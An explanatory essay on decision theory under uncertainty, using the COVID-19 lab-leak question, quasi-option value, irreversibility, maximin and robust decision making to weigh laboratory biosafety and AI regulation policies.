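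The total rises because the laboratory estimate is based on a shorter record. If both records covered 10 decades, the total would be the same whichever origin was true. So Tabarrok is right as long as people know less about how often laboratory pandemics occur than about how often natural ones do, which seems likely. The increase in this example is modest, though, and natural pandemics would still account for nearly three-quarters of the total after a confirmed leak.

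The growth in the number of laboratories raises the expected risk whether the pandemic had a natural or a laboratory origin. It also makes the origin somewhat more important, since a higher estimate of the risk per laboratory would apply to more laboratories.

### Whether informed people had already counted it

Another reply to Tabarrok is that people who had been paying attention already knew about the risk. Scientists were arguing publicly about it by 2014, when the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The economist Scott Sumner made this case in 2021 in *Which laboratory is responsible matters little*, published on The Money Illusion. He doubted that COVID-19 came from a laboratory but thought it scandalous that it could have. He thought scientists should avoid research that could kill 100 million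 people, wherever this virus came from.

Informed people had considered the risk but reached very different conclusions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated that work on a new, transmissible influenza virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per laboratory per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that an infection at his laboratory in Rotterdam would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is more than three million times lower than the bottom of their range.

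Fouchier estimated the risk for one facility in Rotterdam with airtight cabinets, vaccinated staff and a quarantine policy, while Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of US high-security laboratories in general. A leak in Wuhan would not refute his estimate. But he also wrote that the next pandemic was orders of magnitude more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, and a confirmed leak would be strong evidence against that. Lipsitch and Inglesby would have much less reason to change their minds. "Already counted" is therefore a good reply on behalf of people who thought the research dangerous, but not on behalf of those who thought the danger negligible.

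Experts also disagree about whether an answer would change their estimate of future risk. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 168 experts, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, who were asked to imagine conclusive proof that the pandemic began with a research-related accident. Forty-two percent said they would raise their estimate that the next pandemic would start the same way, and 47 percent said they would not change it. The survey did not measure how large the change would be, so many of the 42 percent could agree with Alexander that the estimate should rise a little.

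### People who had no model to update

In *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, the statistician William Briggs's main criticism of Alexander is that most people had never estimated the risk at all. He accepts the arithmetic but calls it useless. He writes that if someone had asked an ordinary person in 2019 about the chance of a deadly virus leaking from a laboratory, the right answer would have been "How would I know?"

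Briggs adds that Bayes's theorem, which Alexander used to revise his probabilities, works only if the hypothesis stays the same. But people's idea of a "lab leak" changed as they learned about furin cleavage sites and laboratory practices, and they dropped some earlier assumptions. He thinks it is absurd to treat such a long and complicated body of evidence as "one extra data point".

He is right that nobody should pretend to have held a precise prior in 2019. But his last objection confuses whether COVID-19 leaked with what a leak would imply about the next decade. The long body of evidence bears on the first question. Alexander is asking the second, taking the leak as given and treating it as a single data point. A government that funds or bans the research also has to act on some view of the risk, even if it never writes down a number.

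The mathematics can also represent the belief "How would I know?", at least roughly, as a very wide prior. This resembles the third row of the table, where the answer made a sixfold difference. So Briggs's best point is a stronger objection to Alexander's conclusion than to his method.

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten made a similar objection. One suggested that before a dramatic event, most people are implicitly deciding whether the subject is worth thinking about. They might give a 95 percent chance that leaks don't matter, 3 percent that they are common and 2 percent that they are rare. If "don't matter" means a 0.1 percent chance per decade, and we use Alexander's figures for the other two theories, this person's forecast starts at about 1.3 percent. A confirmed leak raises it to 27 percent, almost exactly the same as the final forecast of Alexander's better-informed person. A confirmed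 natural origin lowers it to about 1 percent.

Many policies have thresholds between 1 and 27 percent, so the origin matters a lot for this person. But they could get some of the same benefit without knowing the origin. Another reader said they raised their estimate when they learned that scientists studied animal respiratory viruses in laboratories that did not require respirators, and would have done so even if COVID-19 had never happened. That information is available now, so a legislator who knows little about virology can ask how many laboratories do such work and under what precautions. The answer should narrow the gap between the two forecasts.

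### When a single event should change more than a number

Alexander allows several exceptions to his argument. The most relevant is an event that exposes a flaw in the model behind the forecast. His deliberately silly example is a terrorist attack that turns out to be the work of the Illuminati, who had previously only manipulated financial markets. Anyone who learned this should expect more attacks than before, because their old forecast left out a group of attackers.

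If investigators found that the COVID-19 virus had escaped through a procedure that everyone considered safe, the estimated risk should rise for every laboratory that uses that procedure. If they found a mistake specific to one laboratory, the estimate for other laboratories should rise much less. If the leak was an infection during field sampling, we would learn little from it about the danger of gain-of-function research. Alexander's calculation puts all of these cases in one category, so it probably understates how much we could learn from a full account of an accident.

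His other main exception is coordination. He argues that dramatic events may teach experts little, but they help people who already want the same change to act together. He compares a leak to the allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Hollywood insiders already knew that abuse was common, but few would start a campaign they expected to lose. The allegations made the problem public knowledge, so everyone who wanted change could see that others would support it. Similarly, legislators who have long wanted stricter laboratory rules might finally push for them after a confirmed leak, even if their estimate of the risk had barely changed.

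This gives the origin question a political importance that the forecasts don't measure, whichever origin is proved. Proof of a natural origin would lower Alexander's forecast by only about one percentage point, but it could remove the best opportunity to pass laboratory reforms. Alexander thinks activists should use such opportunities, though he regrets that they need them.

An unresolved origin is much less useful for this purpose, because people can rally around an event only if they expect others to accept that it happened, and supporters of laboratory reform cannot expect that of a leak. Campaigning on a leak also risks driving away people who favour safer laboratories but believe the virus came from the market. One of Alexander's readers warned that campaigns built on a crisis tend to become partisan and to produce reforms that are too narrow. Reformers who want a broad coalition may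 therefore do better to rally people around accidents that both sides agree happened.

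## Waiting for information that may never come

Sometimes the origin of the virus affects a decision, as it did for the broad ban on risky experiments in the earlier example. A government can then delay the decision and hope for an answer. The earlier calculation of an answer's value assumed that the answer would arrive before the choice and that waiting for it had no downside. In practice, each year of waiting has a downside, and the answer may not come.

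### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A government that preserves the land can still develop it in ten years, but one that develops it cannot get the wilderness back. If knowledge improves, only the government that preserved the land can act on what it learns. To justify development, the expected benefits should therefore exceed the expected costs by some margin.

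Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forest. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Economists use the term *irreversibility effect* for the extra caution that is justified when a choice can't be undone and planners expect to learn more later.

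The benefit of holding back is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Ben Bernanke applied the idea to business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), concluding that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

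People seem to understand fairly well that expecting more information is a reason to avoid irreversible choices. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports that subjects who expected more information chose less irreversible positions, as Henry predicted. But some students in Bastardi and Shafir's experiments waited for useless news, which suggests that people may also hold back when they shouldn't.

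### A two-period example

Suppose a government must decide whether to approve research that nobody can stop once it begins, perhaps because the methods will spread. The research yields 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and −50 in each if it is dangerous, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. The expected value per period is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so approving the research now is worth 8.

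If the government waits and learns the answer before the second period, it will approve the research only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 8 even though the government loses a period of research. If the answer never comes, the government approves the research a period late and gets only 4.

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with an answer minus the value of waiting without one, or 9 − 4 = 5. Deferring gives up the 4 that the first period would have yielded. Since 5 is more than 4, waiting is better under Bernanke's rule.

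All of this assumes the answer is certain to arrive. If it arrives with probability q, waiting is worth 4 + 5q, which exceeds the 8 from approving now only when q is above 80 percent. The required probability is much lower when the research would run for longer. Over ten periods, approving it now is worth 40. Waiting one period is worth 81 with an answer and 36 without, so a 9 percent chance of an answer is enough to justify waiting.

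The possibility that a question may never be resolved is therefore not a sufficient argument against waiting. Whether to wait depends mainly on how likely an answer is during the delay, compared with how long the decision will matter. On these numbers, someone who sees a 2 percent chance that the origin question will be settled next year should wait a year only if the research would otherwise run for more than 41 years.

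The example also depends on how the answer arrives and whether the government can reverse its decision. For the two-period version, the table lists the value of approving the research now and then the value of waiting one period.

| | Answer comes with time | Answer comes only from doing the research | Answer never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the research | 8 / **9** | **8** / 4 | **8** / 4 |
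| The government can stop it after one period | **13** / 9 | **13** / 4 | **8** / 4 |

Waiting is better in only one of the six cases, the one Arrow and Fisher had assumed. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in their model information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land.

The bottom row is too optimistic for some dangers, because stopping the research might not stop the harm. For example, closing a laboratory would not bring back a virus that had already escaped. If one period of dangerous research does the full damage of 100, being able to stop later does not make starting without knowing any more valuable. Approving now is again worth 8, and waiting for a timely answer is again worth 9.

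### What follows if no answer is coming

If uncertainty is permanent, neither side of the debate can justify delay by the prospect of learning more. Some people say governments should not regulate laboratories or AI until they know how large the danger is. Others say researchers should pause until they know the work is safe. Both present the delay as temporary, but if no answer is coming, they have to defend it as a permanent policy.

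If no more information will come, the right policy depends on the current odds. With a 10 percent chance of danger, the government in the example should approve the research today. With a 20 percent chance, each period has an expected value of −2, and the government should refuse permanently. Someone who wants a pause because they think the chance is 20 percent, and who expects to learn nothing more, is in effect proposing a ban.

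The 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems shows how easily a temporary delay can blur into an open-ended one. It asked for a pause of at least six months, but it also said, in a passage quoted in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". That requirement could last indefinitely.

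Waiting for an answer also gives power to whoever can withhold it. If the United States made its laboratory rules depend on China's records, officials in Beijing would decide when the rules changed. Gollier and Treich warn more generally in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit a lack of scientific evidence.

### Other reasons to wait

A government that no longer expects a final answer may still expect partial evidence. Suppose a study will classify the research as safe or dangerous before the second period and will be right with probability a. Approving the research only if the study classifies it as safe is worth 14a − 5, so waiting beats approving now only if the study is right more than 93 percent of the time. In the ten-period version, about 67 percent is enough. Even modest evidence can therefore justify a short delay to a long programme. That evidence need not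 concern the original question, and an inspection of the laboratory that wants to do the work might be more useful than another study of Wuhan.

Safeguards may also get cheaper or better. In the two-period example, waiting for a new containment method is worthwhile if it would cut the loss in the dangerous case from 50 to less than 10, but only if laboratories have to build the method in from the start. If they could add it later, the government should approve the research now and require the method when it is ready.

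The technology may also improve. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, shows that faster expected progress can make full deployment today less attractive compared with waiting or running a pilot. A firm that delays for this reason is avoiding commitment to a system that will soon be obsolete, rather than waiting to find out whether AI is dangerous.

None of these reasons supports an open-ended delay, because each depends on something that should happen by a rough date, and a government can check whether it did. Winter and Bullock base their AI proposals in *Radical Optionality* on keeping options open in this way.

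### Irreversible losses on both sides

So far this section has treated starting the research as the irreversible act, but restricting it can also cause irreversible losses. The worst fears about laboratories involve permanent harm, since nobody can bring back the dead or reliably remove a virus that has spread around the world. If a ban delays a vaccine by three years, the deaths the vaccine would have prevented in that time are permanent too. A team that breaks up may never re-form, and a rule may outlast the reason for it because nobody can assemble a majority to repeal it.

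The OECD makes the same point about spending. Money for specialised equipment, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to recover, so the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A government that builds a high-containment laboratory, for example, and then learns that the risk was small cannot get its money back.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about deaths from delay further than most. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, but he counts only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations would count human extinction as a far greater loss, and should accept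 much less risk.

Irreversibility can therefore favour either side, depending on how much harm each mistake would do and how long it would last. Most lost research can be partly recovered because another team can do it later, which makes a temporary restriction easier to justify than a permanent one. In the example, with a 20 percent chance of danger and an answer due after one period, a pause is worth 8 and a permanent ban is worth nothing. But letting a restriction expire is also hard to reverse if legislators would never pass it again.

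### When learning is no reason for caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build the road, and less secure when the choice is how much of something to do and the harm builds up over time. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a society that consumes a substance in two periods. The substance may be toxic, and the damage depends on the total consumed. Scientists report their findings between the periods.

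The prospect of better science affects current consumption in two opposite ways. Society expects to be better off because it will be able to respond more precisely later, so it has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its future will also depend more on what scientists report, and a cautious society prepares for that uncertainty by consuming less today.

The balance depends on the utility function v, which describes how much society values each level of consumption. Gollier and colleagues use two standard measures of its shape:

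- absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, which measures dislike of risk
- absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly risk encourages saving

Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of better science justifies more caution now only if absolute prudence (P) is at least twice absolute risk aversion (A). In the most common family of utility functions, this means that relative risk aversion must be no higher than 1. At exactly 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of a little more, and the prospect of learning has no effect on current consumption unless irreversibility limits later choices. The estimates of relative risk aversion they cite run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the condition holds.

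In their numerical example with relative risk aversion of 0.5, going from no information to the best information they considered cut current consumption from 10 to 4. It fell below 2 when they added an irreversibility constraint, under which society could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed naturally. With relative risk aversion of 2 and no such constraint, better information raised current consumption. With the constraint, better information could either raise or lower consumption.

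Losing hope of an answer can be a reason for caution, although in the two-period example it was a reason to go ahead. In the model with relative risk aversion of 2 and no constraint, society consumes more today because it expects to learn in time to cut back. If it discovered that no answer was coming, it should consume less. Similarly, a government that has let a risky activity grow because it expects to learn soon how dangerous it is may have to tighten its rules if it finds that no answer is coming.

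Climate change has been the main test of the irreversibility effect. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of two general conditions from earlier work. One condition guarantees that the effect holds and the other that its opposite does, so economists cannot use either to determine whether the effect applies to warming. Gollier and colleagues trace the difficulty to the build-up of greenhouse gas, which means today's emissions affect future welfare directly as well as limiting later choices. They also doubt that the irreversibility in such models matters much. The constraint is that emissions cannot fall below zero, but society is unlikely ever to want to cut them that far, so it probably gives no reason to keep options open.

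Times Higher Education reported that the Ulphs had found that cutting emissions would be economically damaging and that raising them might even help. Their theoretical result concerns only whether the prospect of learning should make today's cuts larger or smaller than they would otherwise be, and deep cuts could be justified in both cases. Economists also do not agree that the exceptions are common. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise.

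Approving a single dangerous experiment is much like building Henry's road, so the irreversibility effect should apply if an answer is coming. Deciding how many laboratories to fund, or how quickly to expand the use of AI, is more like choosing a level of emissions.

### Economic models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. It models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

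Learning in this model requires only the passage of time. As long as no disaster occurs, the probability μ that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which it would arrive. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent and suppose that a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years to arrive on average. With those figures, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

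The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first, beginning with the least dangerous sectors, and speed up later. In one example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster worse and puts the largest benefits further in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

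Firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at different rates in different sectors. If that isn't feasible, a government could let firms in low-risk sectors decide whether to adopt it and bar its use in high-risk sectors until a set date.

The slow schedule depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger from years without a disaster. The model excludes a danger that is large today and permanently hidden, because λ is both the rate at which disaster strikes and the rate at which society learns. If λ is very low, society learns almost nothing but also faces little risk each year, and under the model it should adopt sooner.

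*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which harm becomes visible only through use, and the chance of noticing it equals the scale of adoption. This favours faster adoption if society can reverse it. If society can't, people who already expected AI to be worth adopting should slow down, while some who expected it to be harmful should try it on a limited scale.

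In the earlier research example, if there is nothing to learn, the research is worth starting only when the chance of danger is below 17 percent. If the research is reversible and a full trial reveals whether it is dangerous, that limit rises to 29 percent. If the research is irreversible and the chance of danger is 18 percent, it should still start under Gans's assumptions, at about 46 percent of full scale.

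Gans's commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause. This is sensible for the harms he mostly has in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, where early signs appear while the damage is still limited. It is much less convincing for a danger whose first clear sign would be the catastrophe itself. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) has the same problem. It finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, but no laboratory or AI company could pay for a $10 trillion pandemic.

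Newer models allow for both kinds of learning. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know what a firm is privately learning. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result by letting the firm develop freely up to a hard limit. Their *Technology Speed Limits* adds learning from the passage of time. The best rule is then a cap on how fast the firm can scale up, which the regulator revises as information arrives. If no information ever arrived, the regulator would have no reason to raise the cap gradually and would set a fixed limit on the first day, based on what it already believed.

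Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss waiting in order to build protections, which could be worthwhile even if nobody learns how dangerous the technology was to begin with. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how long this might take for a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. The final system's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. On Gan's central assumption, this would take at least 17 months if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, and the regulator can allow 30 months in total.

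If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, a company can work only on safety at first and then follow its original development path a year late. In his scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get over five years.

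Delay is also dangerous in this model, because existing systems remain in use and pose some risk every month. A pause that produces no safety research prolongs that exposure without making later systems any safer. The scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. A regulator can act without settling how dangerous AI is, but it needs some evidence of how much a one-year delay will improve safety before it can promise that the delay will be enough.

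## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

The examples so far have mostly used a definite probability, such as a 10 percent chance that a line of research is dangerous, but real estimates can be too far apart for that. Fouchier's estimate of laboratory risk was millions of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and averaging the two would satisfy neither side. Analysts call this *deep uncertainty*. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes it as a situation where those involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

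Deep uncertainty is a problem for US federal rule-making, which has centred on cost-benefit analysis since 1981. Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) explains that the method works when analysts can estimate the probabilities of harmful outcomes reasonably reliably. They often can't for catastrophes, which may be unprecedented (runaway AI) or extremely rare (a global pandemic from a new virus). Leaving the catastrophe out could seriously skew the analysis, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) acknowledges that decision science has no agreed way to include it.

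There are rules for choosing without probabilities. They can give different answers to the same problem.

### Three policies and one table of losses

Suppose a government does not know whether the underlying risk of laboratory accidents is high or low. The invented losses below combine the harm from accidents, the cost of the policy and the value of any research it prevents. The loss under a ban is slightly smaller when the risk is high than when it is low, assuming that accident-prone laboratories would have produced less useful research.

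| Policy | Loss if risk is high | Loss if risk is low | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Upgrade safety | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Broad ban | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses from the three acts are 90, 30 and 25, and the ban is the maximin choice because its worst loss is 25.

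*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed, is the rule of choosing the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret is how much more it loses than the best act available in the same situation. If the risk is high, the best act is the ban, with a loss of 20, so doing nothing has a regret of 70 and the upgrade a regret of 10. If the risk is low, the best act is doing nothing, so the upgrade has a regret of 10 and the ban a regret of 25. Under this rule, the upgrade is the best choice because its regret is only 10 in either case.

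Someone who is willing to use a probability can minimise expected loss instead. If p is the chance that the risk is high, the expected losses are:

- do nothing: 90p
- upgrade safety: 10 + 20p
- broad ban: 25 − 5p

Doing nothing is best when p is below one in seven, the upgrade is best from there up to 60 percent, and the ban is best above 60 percent. People can therefore disagree a good deal about p and still agree on the upgrade. Someone who puts p at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 55 percent would both choose it.

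The origin of COVID-19 affects this choice only by changing p. If the two theories in Alexander's calculation stood for the two columns here, p would be about 76 percent after a confirmed leak and 42 percent after a confirmed natural origin. His imaginary person should then choose the ban after a leak and the upgrade otherwise.

The upgrade is not the best policy in either column. A government that knew the risk was high would choose the ban, and one that knew it was low would do nothing. The sure-thing principle therefore doesn't support the upgrade here, and the upgrade is appealing only because the government doesn't know the risk. A government that adopts the upgrade still has good reason to keep investigating how dangerous laboratories are. At p = 30 percent, the upgrade has an expected loss of 16, while a government that learned the true risk before choosing would expect to lose only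 6.

### Robust decision making

Two columns are enough to show how the rules differ, but a real policy could face thousands of different futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed *robust decision making* (RDM) for such cases. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts RDM with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future.

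The method has its roots in an argument at RAND over computer simulations of combat. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered "insight" rather than predictions. RDM makes that insight more specific by using models to find out when a plan would fail. It has five steps, which analysts usually repeat several times:

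1. The people with a stake in the decision set out their goals, the options, the main uncertainties and how these are connected.
2. Analysts run each option through a model many times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option meets its goals from those in which it fails.
4. They compare the options under those conditions, often showing how likely the conditions would have to be for one option to beat another.
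5. They look for new or improved options that do better, and test those too.

The thresholds of one in seven and 60 percent are a very simple version of what the fourth step produces. Legislators can see which beliefs about the risk would justify which vote, without first agreeing on the risk.

An early RDM study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts selected 1,611 futures that reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in their mid-21st-century emissions. Combining taxes and subsidies had low regret across a wide range of these futures and was also the minimax-regret choice.

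The improved options in the fifth step are often adaptive. For example, a government could upgrade laboratory safety now and announce that a certain number of staff infections in upgraded laboratories would trigger a ban. The government could observe these infections itself, unlike the records in Wuhan. Researchers have also proposed this kind of robust planning for AI incidents.

RDM does not specify what "robust" means. If it means being the best option in the most futures, the upgrade fails, since it is best in neither column. If it means coming within 10 of the best option in every future, only the upgrade qualifies. If analysts instead test values of p from 0 to 100 percent in equal steps, the upgrade has the lowest expected loss in about 46 percent of runs, the ban in 40 percent and doing nothing in 14 percent. Analysts who choose the definition after seeing the results can pick one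 that favours the option they already liked.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. This seems right for laboratory risk, where opponents of a rule can always attack the forecast behind it instead of the rule itself. But robust decision making (RDM) can test a policy only against dangers included in the model. If the model leaves out infections during field sampling, a policy that ignores them will look robust. Researchers also need to evaluate more thoroughly whether the method improves decisions in practice.

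### How "no regrets" loosened

A no-regret measure, in the strict sense, leaves us no worse off than doing nothing, whatever the answer to the disputed question. The upgrade is robust on a reasonable definition but fails this test, because it loses 10 if the risk is low, while doing nothing loses 0. Its supporters can call it a hedge that risks only a small loss, but not a no-regret measure.

The phrase became prominent in climate policy. In early 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that the world probably shouldn't wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty. He called for "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change", and gave energy efficiency and reforestation as examples. The panel's chairman, Bert Bolin, replied that better efficiency was critically important but would not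 be enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*.

"No regrets", which meant adopting policies that were useful in their own right, then became one of three principles behind the US position in the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The administration also refused binding emissions targets. So the principle gave the government a reason to adopt useful policies while the science was uncertain, and to go no further.

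Climate economists defined "no regrets" strictly. The benefits of a no-regrets measure must equal or exceed its cost to society even without counting the benefits of limiting climate change, according to NAB, Vanuatu's national advisory board on climate change. Lower energy bills and cleaner local air do count. The IPCC concluded in the 1990s that most countries had significant opportunities for such measures. It added that the risk of net damage, risk aversion and the precautionary principle all gave reasons to go beyond them.

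The laboratory equivalent would be an upgrade that pays for itself by reducing ordinary staff infections and time lost to accidents, even if there were no chance of a pandemic. The upgrade in the table would need another 10 in such benefits to do so.

Later writers used the phrase much more loosely. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* used it to argue for deregulation, including "free flight", a change in air traffic rules that it said could cut the energy used per flight by up to 17 percent. CoastAdapt's *What is adaptation*, a guide for people managing the effects of climate change on coasts, describes "no-regrets or low-regrets" measures together as measures that bring benefits now and across a range of future climates. A low-regrets measure still has some regrets, so grouping the two drops the strict test of having none.

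In *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, Preston, Mustelin and Maloney searched writing on climate adaptation for "no regrets" and related terms, including "low regrets" and "win-win". Of the 108 documents they found, 71 endorsed the approach and three criticized it. Some writers used "no regrets" for measures with side benefits, while others used it more strictly, for measures with net benefits in every future climate. Many were vague about whose regret they meant. Because the search covered several terms, the count shows how popular these related ideas are rather than how many people accept the strict version.

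Preston and colleagues doubt that many measures are free of regret, because the money could have gone elsewhere and somebody usually objects. They also warn that people who take one easy step may lose interest in harder ones. Both problems would apply to laboratory safety. A government that spends its whole biosafety budget on better ventilation may regret not having spent it on inspections, and may find that legislators are now unwilling to do more.

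Savage's regret is also stricter than the regret in the slogan. If side benefits reduced the upgrade's loss under low risk from 10 to 0, the upgrade would become a no-regret measure in the slogan's sense. But it would still have a regret of 10 in Savage's sense under high risk, because the ban would have done better.

### The case for maximin

Maximin looks overcautious in many everyday decisions, but it has serious defenders where catastrophe is possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviews their arguments in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024). The title refers to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot.

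The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was plausible under three conditions:

- People cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what maximin guarantees them.
- The alternatives could turn out so badly that people could hardly accept the result.

Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, a person who chooses option A either wins $100 or gets shot, and a person who chooses option B either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth an unknown chance of being shot.

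Applied to the table of losses, Rawls's conditions make a good case against doing nothing, which risks a loss of 90, but a weak case for choosing the ban over the upgrade. The upgrade's worst loss is only 5 more than the ban's, and the ban loses 15 more than the upgrade if the risk is low. The argument from catastrophe can therefore justify acting without justifying the most drastic action, although the mechanical rule selects the ban.

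Sunstein considers the objection that maximin is trivial under these conditions, because everyone would avoid a catastrophe if doing so meant giving up almost nothing. He accepts that real cases are seldom so easy. Eliminating every worst case from AI would mean losing very large gains in wealth and health, and doing the same for pandemics might mean keeping people at home indefinitely.

Another standard objection to maximin is that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes people know the probabilities. It would be absurd to give up a 99.9999 percent chance of a wonderful life to avoid a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible one, but a person facing true uncertainty doesn't know those probabilities.

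Many economists, following Savage, deny that such uncertainty exists, because every choice implies a probability. On this view, a government that minimises expected loss and rejects the upgrade as unnecessary is acting as if p were below one in seven. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, which does not mean the dogs know the odds. He is right that an implied probability may not be based on any evidence. But working it out is still useful, because a legislator who sees that their vote makes sense only if p is below one in seven can ask whether they believe it is.

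Sunstein thinks that whether to follow the maximin rule depends on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people lose by avoiding it. He had been harsher in *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), where he called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, while allowing exceptions. One reason he is cautious about the rule is that a society may face hundreds of possible catastrophes. If it spends heavily to eliminate each one, it may have nothing left for dangers that are less extreme but 90 percent likely. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

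Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, applies maximin to AI. He was responding to an argument from the blog AI Snake Oil that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk that nobody can verify. Tokson replies that governments already act on uncertain risks in areas such as climate change and pandemics. He argues that when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He saw SB 1047 as a small step in that direction. The California bill would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI models.

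Tokson's reply successfully answers the claim that uncertainty rules out regulation, but it doesn't really need maximin. He relies on a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something equivalent. Anyone who thinks the risk is even a small fraction of that could support basic safety requirements on expected value alone. He also says that regulation might be unjustified if the likely loss of innovation outweighed the likely harm from AI, a comparison that strict maximin doesn't allow. His position seems closer to an expected-value calculation with rough numbers and some extra weight on catastrophe.

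### When both choices risk catastrophe

Maximin picks the ban in the table only because the table contains no disaster that a ban could cause. Suppose we add a third column for a natural pandemic that the banned research would have helped scientists contain. In that column, the ban loses 100 and the other two policies lose the same as in the low-risk column. The worst losses are then 90 for doing nothing, 30 for the upgrade and 100 for the ban, so maximin picks the upgrade.

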